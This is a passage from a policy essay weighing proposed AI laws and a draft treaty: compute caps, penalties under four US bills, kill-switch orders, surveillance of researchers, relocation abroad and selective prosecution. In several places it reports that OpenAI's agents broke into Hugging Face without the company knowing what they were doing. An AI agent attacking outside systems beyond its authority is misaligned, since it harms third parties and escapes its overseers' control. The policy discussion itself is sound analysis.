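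Modelling from 2026 indicates that determined developers could get round hardware limits of this kind, though at a rising cost. To address this, the draft treaty limits a cluster's total memory to 1,280 gigabytes, in addition to limiting its speed. Scher and colleagues also accept that the limit on chips may have to be lowered, for example to eight H100s. An unmonitored cluster would then need twice as long to do the same work, but inspectors would have more small clusters to find.

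### Penalties and powers

Four American proposals would give the government quite different powers once it found a problem.

| Proposal | Main powers and penalties | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Up to 20 years in prison, and dissolution for companies | An intentional or reckless breach |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Auditors inside laboratories, licences, and criminal penalties for staff | That somebody disabled a safeguard or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system |
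| AI Kill Switch Act | Orders to restrict or shut down a system, and daily fines | That the system could cause catastrophic harm |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court order blocking a model | An imminent catastrophic risk |

S. 5493 has the harshest penalties. Its "corporate death penalty" would permanently end a company's business, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, so a court could not undo a mistake. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice by having employees destroy documents about its client Enron. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had not made clear to jurors that they could convict only if the firm knew it was doing wrong. The firm had already collapsed, losing almost all of its roughly 28,000 American employees.

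Harsh penalties may also deter less than they seem to. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, whose work Scher cites, has found that the likelihood of getting caught matters more than the length of the sentence. A 20-year sentence with a 1% chance of conviction averages about ten weeks in prison, while a two-year sentence with a 50% chance averages a year. If Congress has limited money and attention for this problem, it would probably deter more people by funding inspectors than by lengthening sentences.

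Khanna's bill emphasizes inspection more. Its auditors would report straight to the new agency, according to Stan, and companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing models. Insurers would therefore have a reason to check a laboratory's precautions. The bill would also make it a crime against humanity to deploy an AI model that destroys civilian populations. This would probably change little, because anyone who deployed such a model would either already be guilty of mass murder or have lost control of the model.

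Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would regulate AI without banning research. It would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to throttle a model, limit access to it, suspend it or switch it off, depending on the threat. Violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day. Supporters include the Alliance for Secure AI, whose head had wanted something more measured than S. 5493.

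An order of this kind suits an emergency because the government doesn't first have to prove a crime. But the fine may be too small to stop the largest companies. A fine of $20 million a day would ruin a company that makes $500 million a year from its AI systems, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that makes $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could pay the fine for months.

The bill's scope is another weakness. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, it would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue "from those systems". A laboratory that used its only powerful model just for internal research might have no such revenue, so the bill could miss the developers that most need a kill switch.

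Anthropic's draft would give the government the least power of the four. Politico published it on 16 October while the company was circulating it confidentially in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

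Involving a judge makes sense because an official who could block any model might do so by mistake, or to punish a company that had annoyed the president. But "imminent" is a very hard standard to meet, because the government would need to know what a model was about to do. In July, even OpenAI did not know what its agents were already doing. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order for up to 14 days on limited evidence. A similar short halt, followed by a full hearing, would protect companies without requiring the government to predict a catastrophe.

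### Surveillance of researchers

Checks strong enough to find secret research could also be used to control people. Scher's list of checks includes lie detectors, sting operations, monitoring software on work computers and secure offices where researchers can't take their phones. He warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that careless officials could do similar damage.

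Supporters reply that few people would be affected. Scher thinks thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could plausibly advance the most capable AI. If so, a government could leave almost everyone else alone. But the estimate rises to tens of millions if it includes all software engineers, and an official afraid of missing somebody would have reason to use the wider definition. Automated review would reduce the intrusion, because no person would read most of the material. Scher also notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, so the problem could become easier as AI does more of the research.

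False alarms would still be a serious problem. Suppose 20,000 researchers each make 1,000 changes to their code in a year, and 100 of those 20 million changes are illegal. An automated reviewer that catches every illegal change and wrongly flags one legal change in a thousand would produce about 20,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 200 would be correct. A flag could justify review by a person, but it would be a very poor basis for a search warrant.

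Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence is a greater threat to freedom than the treaty's powers are. They think that, on the current path, between one and ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology. They would limit abuse of the treaty's powers through international control, narrow authority and transparency. Their argument is persuasive for readers who expect somebody to build a controllable superintelligence soon, but it does little to persuade those who don't, because they would be accepting definite surveillance to prevent a danger they doubt. Whistleblower rewards are easier to defend to both groups because they don't require monitoring anyone.

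### Moving abroad or into hiding

A ban in one country might move the work to another. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Even an agreement between the United States and China would gain only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. The lead may have shrunk since they wrote. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in December 2026.

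Individual researchers could also leave. Congress can punish Americans for what they do abroad if it says so clearly, but countries normally extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both places. A researcher who moved to a country without a ban would probably be safe from extradition there. Large data centres are much harder to move, and export controls could make it difficult to build new ones abroad. S. 5493 calls for international agreements, but its ban would apply to American companies whether or not other countries agreed.

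Secrecy would be a problem even if nobody left. OpenAI publicly admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If its staff had faced 20 years in prison, its lawyers might have advised them to say nothing. A duty to report incidents would help, especially alongside a safe harbour for people who report promptly.

A ban could be useful even if some secret work continued. Scher guesses informally that criminalisation would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, assuming that most people would obey the law, investors would withdraw and the work would carry a stigma. If progress were proportional to effort, a year's progress would take between 10 and 100 years. The true delay would probably be shorter, since the people who carried on might be unusually able and AI could do much of their work. The guess also fits companies better than governments, because a government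 that ran a secret project would be unlikely to prosecute its own staff.

### Choosing whom to prosecute

Reason argues that AI already in use has the traits S. 5493 would ban. If this is right, almost everyone in the industry would be guilty, and prosecutors would decide who faces prison. The government could charge one company and ignore a competitor with a nearly identical model, perhaps because the competitor's chief executive was better connected.

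Courts would offer little protection against selective prosecution. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court required defendants who claim it to show that the government acted with a discriminatory purpose and spared similar people. The defendants alleged racial bias, and they could not obtain the government's files without some evidence that it had spared people of other races. A company that suspected political favouritism would find these requirements at least as hard to meet.

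Supporters can reply that prosecutors have discretion under every criminal law, and that nobody proposes to repeal the speed limit because the police stop only some drivers. That reply is fair when the penalty is a fine, but weaker when it is 20 years in prison. The risk of favouritism also depends on how the law defines the banned work, because a phrase like "could lead to" gives officials far more room to favour someone than a compute limit, which leaves them little. Publishing the reasons for each decision not to prosecute would make favouritism easier to spot.

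Governments could shield their own projects in a similar way. The draft treaty's executive council approves short-notice inspections, and its members must agree on any new action. Read on its own, this requirement would let the United States or China block an inspection of itself. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have no right to refuse such inspections, but Scher notes that no government has ever requested one.
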